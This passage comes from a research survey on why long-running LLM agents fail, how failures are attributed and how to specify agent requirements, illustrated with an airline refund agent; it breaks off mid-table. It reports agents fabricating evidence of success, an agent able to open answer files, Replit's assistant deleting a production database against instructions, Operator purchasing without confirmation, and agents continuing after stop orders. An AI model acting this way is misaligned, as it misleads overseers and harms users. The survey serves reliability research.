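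Agents stopped promptly after lock-in in only 18% of failed runs. In 24%, they mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Agents also claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in. Wang and colleagues found made-up information at the start of many failures, whereas Zhao and colleagues found it mostly at the end. The two groups were counting different things, since a made-up opening time may set off a failure, but an agent that makes up a test result is usually covering up a failure that has already happened.

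Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could spot failing runs in progress. It read the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already locked in. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the runs that had. Given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, this extra information raised the figure from 3% to 22%. At best, the model flagged 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Many errors look normal to an observer who doesn't know the task's requirements. For example, a €60 refund looks ordinary unless the checker knows that the fare carries a €25 fee.

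### When the harness produces the answer

Some failures don't begin with an agent's mistake. The earlier example of a harness that printed answers no model had produced comes from the Magentic-One runs. The content filter rejected the orchestrator's request to update a record of the team's progress, which crashed the run. Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern while annotating, then ran a simple text search for the crash on the raw logs of all 184 Who&When runs. It occurred in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. Of the 26 crashed runs, 25 ended with an answer no model had produced. Because the crashes were found by text search, the result doesn't depend on the model annotator.

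Human annotators for Who&When named one agent as responsible for each failure. For 21 of these 25 runs, they named an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but correcting the mistake wouldn't have stopped the filter from ending the run. A diagnostic tool could therefore score well on these runs by learning to attribute failures to the web agent, and a developer who trusted its diagnosis would try to fix the wrong component.

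Other studies leave such runs out. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of them, nearly a quarter, ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure or the harness. They reasonably excluded these runs because they were studying the behaviour of agents. But an airline measuring how often its booking service works has to count them, because a passenger whose request crashes doesn't have a seat.

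### Why a symptom doesn't identify the cause

Developers often sort failed runs by what visibly went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), with 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Cemri and colleagues derived the list from 150 runs and also released more than 1,600 runs labelled by a language model. Three human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, although Wang and colleagues point out that this figure comes from 15 runs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the list was based on systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and that some modes, such as a conversation reset, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

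Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their own failed runs and compared them with the faults they had traced. The mode "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, an invention in 16, a faulty handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. The other common modes were just as mixed. The same model assigned both the modes and the faults, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the conclusion that one mode can cover several kinds of fault doesn't depend on them.

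Suppose the airline adds a second model call to check refunds, and the checker approves a €60 refund when the correct amount is €35. The label "incorrect verification" would fit all of the following runs, but each needs a different repair.

| Where the error entered | What happened | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The fare-rules tool returned last year's page | The source of the fare rules |
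| Invention | The agent never read the rules and made up a fee of €0 | The lack of any source for the fee |
| Misreading | The agent read the €25 fee but left it out of the calculation | The calculation |
| Handoff | The checker received another passenger's fare | The transfer of data to the checker |

Telling the checker to be more careful might not help in any of these cases, because it could be checking the sum correctly against wrong information.

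Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to connect failures more closely to their causes. Their benchmark, HORIZON, borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers use to work out how each part of a product or process could fail and what would follow. They collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their seven categories fall into two groups:

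- **Process risks**, which arise during a run: disturbances in the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors, and earlier mistakes that build up.
- **Design risks**, which come from how developers built the agent: limited memory, forgotten constraints, and false assumptions.

A model acting as judge put 72.5% of failures in the first group and 27.5% in the second. The split is hard to interpret because, as Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge, one run can belong to several categories. An agent that forgets a constraint and therefore makes a bad plan has both a design problem and a process problem. The labels are also uncertain. The judge reached a kappa of 0.84 on 40 runs, but with only one human annotator, and two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other.

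Still, HORIZON, like the other two studies, describes agents that had the relevant information and didn't use it. It uses "catastrophic forgetting" to mean that a constraint is still in the agent's context but the agent no longer takes it into account. In one example, an agent shopping online filters for new products but many steps later puts a refurbished one in the basket. Zhao and colleagues attribute 15% of decisive errors to neglected requirements, and Wang and colleagues found unused evidence in most of their failed runs. A larger context window wouldn't solve the problem of unused information on its own.

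### Finding the step at fault

Finding the original fault in a run takes far more work than naming a symptom. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would make the failed run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to be correct. If a run contains several, the earliest counts. Taken literally, this means the first mistake in the run, because all later steps are corrected too. The three expert annotators instead looked for the most serious mistake, which can come later. This difference probably explains some of the 37 runs in which Wang and colleagues placed the fault earlier than the experts did, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

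The experts spent 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then tested language models on the same task. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2%. The task remains difficult for newer models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 2,518 runs in which the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in less than a third of the runs.

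Finding the cause of a failure is difficult partly because there may be no single right answer. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same outputs and the same definitions of failure, and the judges still disagreed about the detailed causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can often be plausible causes of the same failure because the agents depend on one another. If one airline agent misreads the fee and another approves the refund without checking it, correcting either mistake would prevent the overpayment.

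## Do larger and newer models make agents reliable?

Agents often fail even when the necessary information is already in their context, so a better model could help. Larger and newer models do complete longer tasks and break fewer rules. But they still give different results on repeated attempts at the same task, and their confidence ratings are often a poor guide to which attempts failed.

### What a larger model adds

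Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that larger models make agents more reliable. They distinguished planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out) and designed a task that requires only execution.

Each model receives a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the experimenter names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the model doesn't have to plan because the experimenter chooses each word.

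Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would have rated them about equal. But in both families, the larger models completed more turns before the share of error-free runs fell below half. The gains didn't seem to shrink as the models grew, although the study included too few sizes to fit a trend.

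Even the best of these models, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula pⁿ, that corresponds to about 95% accuracy per turn, below its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

This task requires no knowledge, so the usual reason developers expect a larger model to help, that it knows more, doesn't apply. Sinha and colleagues split the task into parts to find the source of the errors. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models therefore have difficulty keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. An airline agent has a similar problem when it must remember a fare and a fee while searching for flights and answering the passenger's questions.

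Reasoning before answering made an even larger difference than size. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add up no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add up over 100. The right-hand column below converts the results for four leading models of 2025 into per-step accuracy using pⁿ.

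| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The four models differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step, yet the best completes a list 18 times as long as the worst does. This strongly supports the claim that small gains in accuracy matter a lot on long tasks. The exact lengths are less certain, because Sinha and colleagues ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each. They also accept that doing well at this task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well at long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans.

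### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-total task, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. The growing length of the context could explain this, and so could the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are contributing to the decline.

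Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as the share of wrong answers in it rose. They call the second effect self-conditioning. Larger models largely avoided the first effect, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still self-conditioned and were, if anything, more susceptible than smaller models. The decline doesn't come from carrying one wrong total forward, because the researchers scored each update separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

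A possible explanation is that language models are trained to predict how a text is likely to continue. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. Suppose the airline agent rebooks a party of 40 in a single conversation and gets several of the early refunds wrong. Self-conditioning would make it more likely to get the next refund wrong too, even though that passenger's fare doesn't depend on the others.

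Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models that don't think, which supports the second explanation. The airline could do the same by starting a new context for each passenger, as long as no booking depends on an earlier one.

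Other remedies were less successful. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning didn't remove the effect. Telling the Gemma 3 models to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

It isn't clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in practice. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of those from GAIA (questions that require web browsing and file handling), 33% from WebShop (online shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates depend on judgements about what went wrong, and an agent may repeat a failed search because it has no better idea. Resistance to self-conditioning also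 doesn't protect an agent from a false belief. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory ran on GPT-5, which had the longest list in the table.

### Fifteen models over two years

The running-total experiment varied the model and kept the task simple. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested on more realistic tasks whether successive models had become more reliable as well as more accurate. It covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 *τ-bench* airline tasks without known errors. Each agent tried every task five times.

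Rabanser and colleagues take their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Tool faults with a probability of 20%, altered data formats, and five rewordings of each request |
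| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | A confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Another model, GPT-4o, reading the trajectory |

An overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The score for consistent outcomes starts from the variance of an agent's results on a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

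1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time (p = 0.8) scores only 0.6², or 0.36.

Two airline agents can both have an accuracy of 80% but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at four kinds of request and always fails at a fifth, its average consistency score is 1. If the other succeeds 80% of the time at every kind, it scores 0.36. The airline can send the fifth kind of request to its staff when it uses the first agent, but the second agent could fail on any passenger's request.

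With only five runs per task, the formula scores agents too high. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task would score about 0.49 on average, because it would succeed in all five runs on a third of the tasks by luck. An earlier version of the formula scored agents too low, because it gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, explains the correction. Scores from before the correction aren't comparable with current ones.

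### What improved and what didn't

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were noticeably more accurate. The table shows five of the tracker's 15 agents, with scores averaged over both benchmarks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistent outcomes | Calibration | Discrimination | Tasks with no rule broken |
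|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Least consistent in outcome | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 96% |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 98% |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 99% |

Rule-breaking fell sharply, from a third of tasks for the least accurate agent to 1% for the most accurate. On *τ-bench*, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is the main danger in the airline example.

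Calibration also improved. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks overall could achieve that by reporting 80% confidence for every task, and the airline couldn't use those ratings to decide which bookings to check. Discrimination measures how often a success receives a higher rating than a failure, and random ratings would score 0.5. The most accurate agent in the table scores 0.54. If the airline's staff checked the bookings this agent was least confident about, they would catch few more mistakes than by checking bookings at random.

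Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, reducing accuracy to between 76% and 96% of its original level across the 15 agents. Agents also chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. For example, an airline agent might read the fare rules before computing the price difference in one run and afterward in the next.

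The overall score is weak evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy. It includes robustness, which had little room to improve because every agent already scored at least 0.84 on it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective. The individual measures are stronger evidence, especially discrimination, which did not improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse for some of the newest models.

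### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

For outcomes, a simpler explanation is that an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the table fails 83% of its attempts, but it scores higher for consistent outcomes than GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one depends on it. An agent with an accuracy of 16.7% can't score below 0.44, while an agent with an accuracy of 50% can score as low as zero. Rabanser and colleagues do acknowledge that low accuracy probably explains why some agents were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

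The settings may also have favoured older models. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Users can't change it in reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Some of the variation in newer models may therefore come from randomness that the researchers had switched off in the older ones.

Despite both points, the current capable models are still inconsistent. GPT-5.5's score of 0.71 means that many tasks had mixed results, and an airline would have to use the same default settings. The evidence that small models are better is much weaker.

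The study has other limits. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and reliability can differ greatly between them. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, and nobody checked the safety judge against human ratings. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

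The harness can matter as much as the model. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that a missing software component had lowered the GAIA agent's scores by making it fail every task that involved an Excel file. They also found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answer to its task, which could raise its scores. A better model would not have fixed either fault.

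### Unpredictable errors on long tasks

An agent that makes the same mistake every time is easier to repair than one whose mistakes vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies.

Hägele and colleagues divide error into bias and variance. Suppose the correct refund is €35. One agent always pays €60, and another pays €60 half the time and €10 the other half. Both are wrong by €25 every time, so both have an average squared error of 625. The first agent's error is all bias, because it always overpays by €25. The second agent's error is all variance, because its average payment is correct. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first agent has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 1. The airline might repair the first agent by correcting a misread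 rule, but the second has no single wrong rule to correct.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, safety questions and software repairs, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could have explained the result, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although their average scores were similar.

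The comparison doesn't prove that longer runs cause incoherence. A model that makes a mistake may need more actions to recover, so the mistake may be what makes the run long. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, which fits the finding that thinking helps models complete longer tasks. A developer can reasonably give an agent a larger reasoning budget and still treat an unusually long run as a warning.

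Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a larger model cuts bias from 60 to 6 and variance from 40 to 24, its incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%. Higher incoherence in larger models may therefore mean only that size removes systematic mistakes faster than random ones.

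Random mistakes still matter for an agent after systematic ones have gone. Hägele and colleagues note that running the model again often fixes an inconsistent failure. But a rerun comes too late if the agent's mistake has already taken effect, such as when an airline has paid the wrong refund.

### Adding more agents

Developers can also spend computing power on several agents instead of one larger model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

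- In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system combines their results.
- In a centralised team, the agents work through a coordinator.
- In a decentralised team, agents exchange messages directly.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator as well as direct messages.

They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget for each arrangement.

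The results depended on whether the work could be divided. On financial analysis, a centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent, and on web browsing, decentralised teams did 9.2% better. On a planning task in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so an 80% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 72%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication. A single agent has the whole history of the task in its context, but a team has to compress that history into messages that leave things out. A vote among agents can discard a mistake on short problems with one final answer, such as small programming exercises, but on a long task one agent can build on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams,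 where the coordinator could check work before combining it.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the work required many tools, or when the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The airline booking meets all three conditions for a poor result, because it needs several tools, the refund depends on the fare rules and the new flight, and a current model can complete most such requests alone. The airline might still use several agents to search for flights across many other carriers, since those searches don't depend on each other.

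Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a team had less computing power than a single agent would. The study therefore shows the effect of dividing a budget, and a developer who pays for additional computing might get better results. Its statistical model is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting a score. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adds that earlier work has attributed the limits of larger teams to redundant outputs, too little diversity, and coordination overhead.

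### Would a good enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could safely report complete confidence every time.

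Under the formula for consistent outcomes, an agent's accuracy must be close to perfect to guarantee a high score. For a given accuracy a, the average score is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, which gives a minimum of (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with 80% accuracy could fail the same tasks every time, or it could fail unpredictably on any task.

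The data give the objection some support. The six most accurate agents in Princeton's tracker are also the six most reliable overall, so a developer who knows nothing else should probably choose the more accurate model. But agents of similar accuracy can still differ in ways that matter. One agent with 79.0% accuracy broke a rule in 6% of tasks, while another with 80.0% accuracy did so in 1%. However, the first agent's confidence ratings predicted its mistakes better, with a discrimination score of 0.66 compared with 0.54. An airline might therefore prefer the first agent if its staff review doubtful bookings, and the second if they review none.

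Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe failures are. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A benchmark that reports only a success rate would count either incident as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

They argue that the more an agent does without review, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could still be useful to an airline clerk who checks each change before it takes effect. If the same agent changed bookings and paid refunds on its own, one passenger in ten would have a problem, and the airline wouldn't know which ones.

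## What must be specified before an agent is built?

Before an airline lets an agent change bookings and pay refunds without review, it has to decide what the agent may do, when it must ask somebody, and when it must stop. These decisions are part of requirements engineering, the area of software development that establishes what a system should do, what limits it must respect, and how people will judge whether it is acceptable. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers on building LLM agents and found that requirements made up the smallest share of the research and testing the largest. Without a written requirement, a tester has to guess what counts as a failure.

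Wang and colleagues traced 13 of their 95 failed runs to this stage, when the goal, permissions and budget are set. In ten of those 13, the fault was in messages or delegation between agents.

### Why a prompt is a poor specification

Developers often write an agent's requirements into its prompt. An airline agent's prompt might read, "Follow the fare rules, confirm changes with the customer and issue any refund due." This doesn't specify whether the agent may refund €2,000, how often it may retry a failed payment, or what it should do if the fare rules don't load. The developer may never have considered these cases, so the agent's behavior in them depends on the model and may vary from one run to the next.

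*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The study used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the output against every requirement separately. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Many of the airline's most important requirements are conditional, for example waiving the change fee if the airline moved the flight.

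A model's ability to guess requirements that the prompt leaves out may change from one version to the next. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the number of requirements grew. The models are now old and the tasks involved single answers, so these percentages don't apply to current agents.

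Even with a better model, the prompt would still be one block of text that affects every behaviour at once. Song (2026) observes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that editing a long prompt to fix one case routinely breaks another. If the developer keeps the requirements in a separate list, each can be tested separately, whether or not it appears in the prompt. Yang and colleagues could measure the unstated requirements only because they had such a list.

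### Whether to build an agent at all

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that teams leave two decisions implicit in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings: whether a task needs an agent, and how much authority to give the agent. They propose a document for each.

A team completes the Agency Justification Record before it chooses a design. To justify an agent, a task should meet most of the record's six criteria. Arora and colleagues apply the record to two invented projects. One is a hospital discharge system in which several agents check the patient's medication, arrange insurance and appointments, and draft instructions. The other is a system that comments on proposed changes to a company's code.

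| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance | Met: exceptions are common | Not met: the steps are mostly known |
| The task involves unstructured information | Met: clinical notes and insurers' letters | Not met: explicit rules and structured code changes |
| The task requires action across systems | Met: patient records and insurers' systems | Not met: read-only access to one repository |
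| Somebody can check progress | Met: medication checks and clinicians' signatures | Met: accuracy of the comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Met: a clinician approves the result | Met: a developer checks each comment |
| The agent has a measurable advantage over a simpler system | Met: target of 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patients | Not met: little expected gain |

Arora and colleagues accept the hospital agent and reject the code-review agent. The company can still use a language model to write the comments, but the model doesn't need to plan its own steps.

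Nobody can confirm an agent's advantage before building it, so the last criterion requires the team to commit to a threshold and a method of measurement. This stops the team from lowering its target after seeing the results. The sample also has to be large enough to make a chance success unlikely. If the hospital's staff now make a medication error in 30% of discharges, an agent with the same error rate would still have about a one in ten chance of appearing to meet the target of 20% fewer errors over 90 patients.

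Some conditions rule out an agent however many criteria it meets. These apply if a fixed workflow already does the job, nobody can verify the outcome, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the division looks neat. Taken literally, the ban on high-stakes actions would exclude the hospital system, since a wrong medication list can injure a patient. Arora and colleagues avoid this by not letting the agents sign a discharge order or send instructions to a patient. Whether an agent is ruled out therefore depends on what it is allowed to do, and a team can't complete the justification record without at least drafting those permissions.

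The airline agent fails this assessment if an ordinary web form already handles most flight changes. To justify an agent, the airline could commit to having it resolve 20% more requests without staff than the form does, over several thousand requests, without increasing wrong refunds.

### Setting the limits of delegation

Once a team has justified an agent, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. Arora and colleagues divide this into six parts:

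- Purpose covers the goal, the success criteria and the conditions for giving up. The hospital system stops if data have been missing from a patient's chart for two hours.
- Authority divides actions into three tiers. The agent takes autonomous actions without review, proposes advisory actions for a person to approve, and never takes prohibited actions, whatever its instructions.
- Memory covers which sources the agent trusts and what it may keep. The hospital agents delete a patient's details when the case closes.
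- Coordination covers when agents ask questions, hand over work or call a person. If the medication and insurance agents disagree, a clinician decides.
- Assurance covers monitoring, logs and planned attacks on the system, such as hiding malicious instructions in a discharge note.
- Evolution covers changes to models, tools and prompts. A new model has to pass tests of the authority tiers and the escalation rules as well as tests of accuracy.

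Arora and colleagues note that "keep trying" is itself a requirements decision, and that leaving out a limit is a common cause of runaway behaviour. In their example, the hospital system escalates a conflict after "N attempts", but a real policy would need a value for N.

Neither document has a record of use in the field. Arora and colleagues developed them in consultation with two senior practitioners, illustrated them with these two examples, and name trials on real systems as the next step. The questions are sensible, but nobody yet knows whether answering them prevents failures or whether teams would keep the answers up to date.

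### A contract for the airline agent

A delegation policy covers everything an agent does. For a single task, Wang and colleagues write the specification as

S = (G, I, A, B)

where the letters stand for the four parts introduced earlier: the goal, the invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), the authorised actions and the budget.

Specifying the goal isn't enough. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in a digital workspace, reports 4,461 unsafe runs. In 818 of them, the delivered result contained no evidence of the unsafe behaviour, and 810 of those 818 completed the task. A developer who checked only the goal G would have accepted all 810.

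The airline's contract for one flight change could look like this. The limits are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal (G) | The booking shows the flight the passenger chose, and the airline has refunded exactly what it owes |
| Invariants (I) | No change without the passenger's agreement to the flight and price; no fee if the airline moved the flight; no fare rules more than a day old; at most one refund per change |
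| Autonomous actions (A) | Fetch this passenger's booking, read the fare rules, search for flights, compute the price difference, refund up to €100 after a confirmed change |
| Advisory actions (A, once approved) | Write the change, if the passenger approves; refund more than €100 or waive a fee, if a member of staff approves |
| Prohibited actions (never in A) | Open another passenger's booking, edit the fare rules, send a refund to a different card |
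| Budget (B) | 30 tool calls, ten minutes excluding time spent waiting for people, two attempts at any failed lookup |
| Stop conditions | The passenger withdraws; staff order a stop; current fare rules are unavailable; the booking system hasn't confirmed a change within five minutes; the budget runs out |

Unlike the prompt, this contract has entries that a tester can check one by one. Writing it also shows that A, the set of authorised actions, must depend on the state of the run rather than be a fixed list of tools. The tool that writes a change is off limits at step 5 and becomes available only after the passenger agrees at step 6.

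### Stopping, asking and handing over

A stop condition also has to cover unfinished work. Suppose the budget runs out just after step 7. The passenger has moved to the cheaper flight, but the airline still owes her €35. The agent should give staff the booking number, the confirmed change and the unpaid amount. If it has to stop before the booking system replies, it should report the outcome as unknown, because the request may still go through.

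*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes a scenario in which an agent receives an order to stop, pause or cancel. According to the paper, the agent should hold any queued operations, save its state, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order but carries on fails. The airline could turn this into a requirement that anyone can check from a log: after a stop order, the agent makes no state-changing call until an authorised person lets it resume.

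Song distinguishes three responses short of completing the task, all of which developers might otherwise record as "not resolved":

- The agent abstains if it lacks the evidence it needs, for example because the fare rules won't load.
- It escalates if the decision belongs to a person, such as a refund above €100.
- It clarifies if the request is ambiguous, such as "a later flight" when there are three.

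The airline can better see what to fix if it counts abstentions and escalations separately. Many abstentions point to unreliable data, while many escalations may mean that the refund limit is too low. Song also counts avoidable abstentions, where the agent had the evidence and authority to act but didn't. This count helps identify an agent that stays safe by handing over every case.

Song's rule for abstaining depends on distinguishing a lookup that finds nothing from one that fails. A lookup can return a current value, return an outdated one, find no match, or fail. If the lookup for a change fee times out, the agent must not treat the fee as €0. If the lookup works and finds no fee, €0 may be correct, but only if the airline guarantees that its table lists every fee.

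### From a hazard to a checkable rule

The airline's contract can protect only against dangers its developers thought of. Engineers in aviation and autonomous vehicles use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to list such dangers. STPA doesn't assume that an accident requires a broken part. This suits agents, whose tools can cause harm in combination even when each works as designed.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. In its example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and discloses the reason in an email to a colleague. Doshi and colleagues first identify the people the system affects and what each of them values, then turn those values into possible losses. For each loss, they look for behaviour that could cause it, write requirements against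 that behaviour, and refine the requirements into rules about the order of tool calls and the movement of data.

The same approach works for a refund that the airline agent issues before the booking system has confirmed the change. The steps below follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

1. Define the losses and hazards. The airline could lose money, and the passenger could lose a seat. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, it is that a passenger's refunds don't match the booking she holds.
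2. Model the control structure. The agent controls the booking system and the payment service by sending them requests, and they send back confirmations and receipts. Staff can overrule the agent.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which an action can be unsafe, shown in the table below.
4. Find the causes. The agent might take "request received" to mean "change confirmed", or send both requests at once. The flight might sell out in between.

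| Type of unsafe action | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The agent pays nothing after a confirmed change to a cheaper flight |
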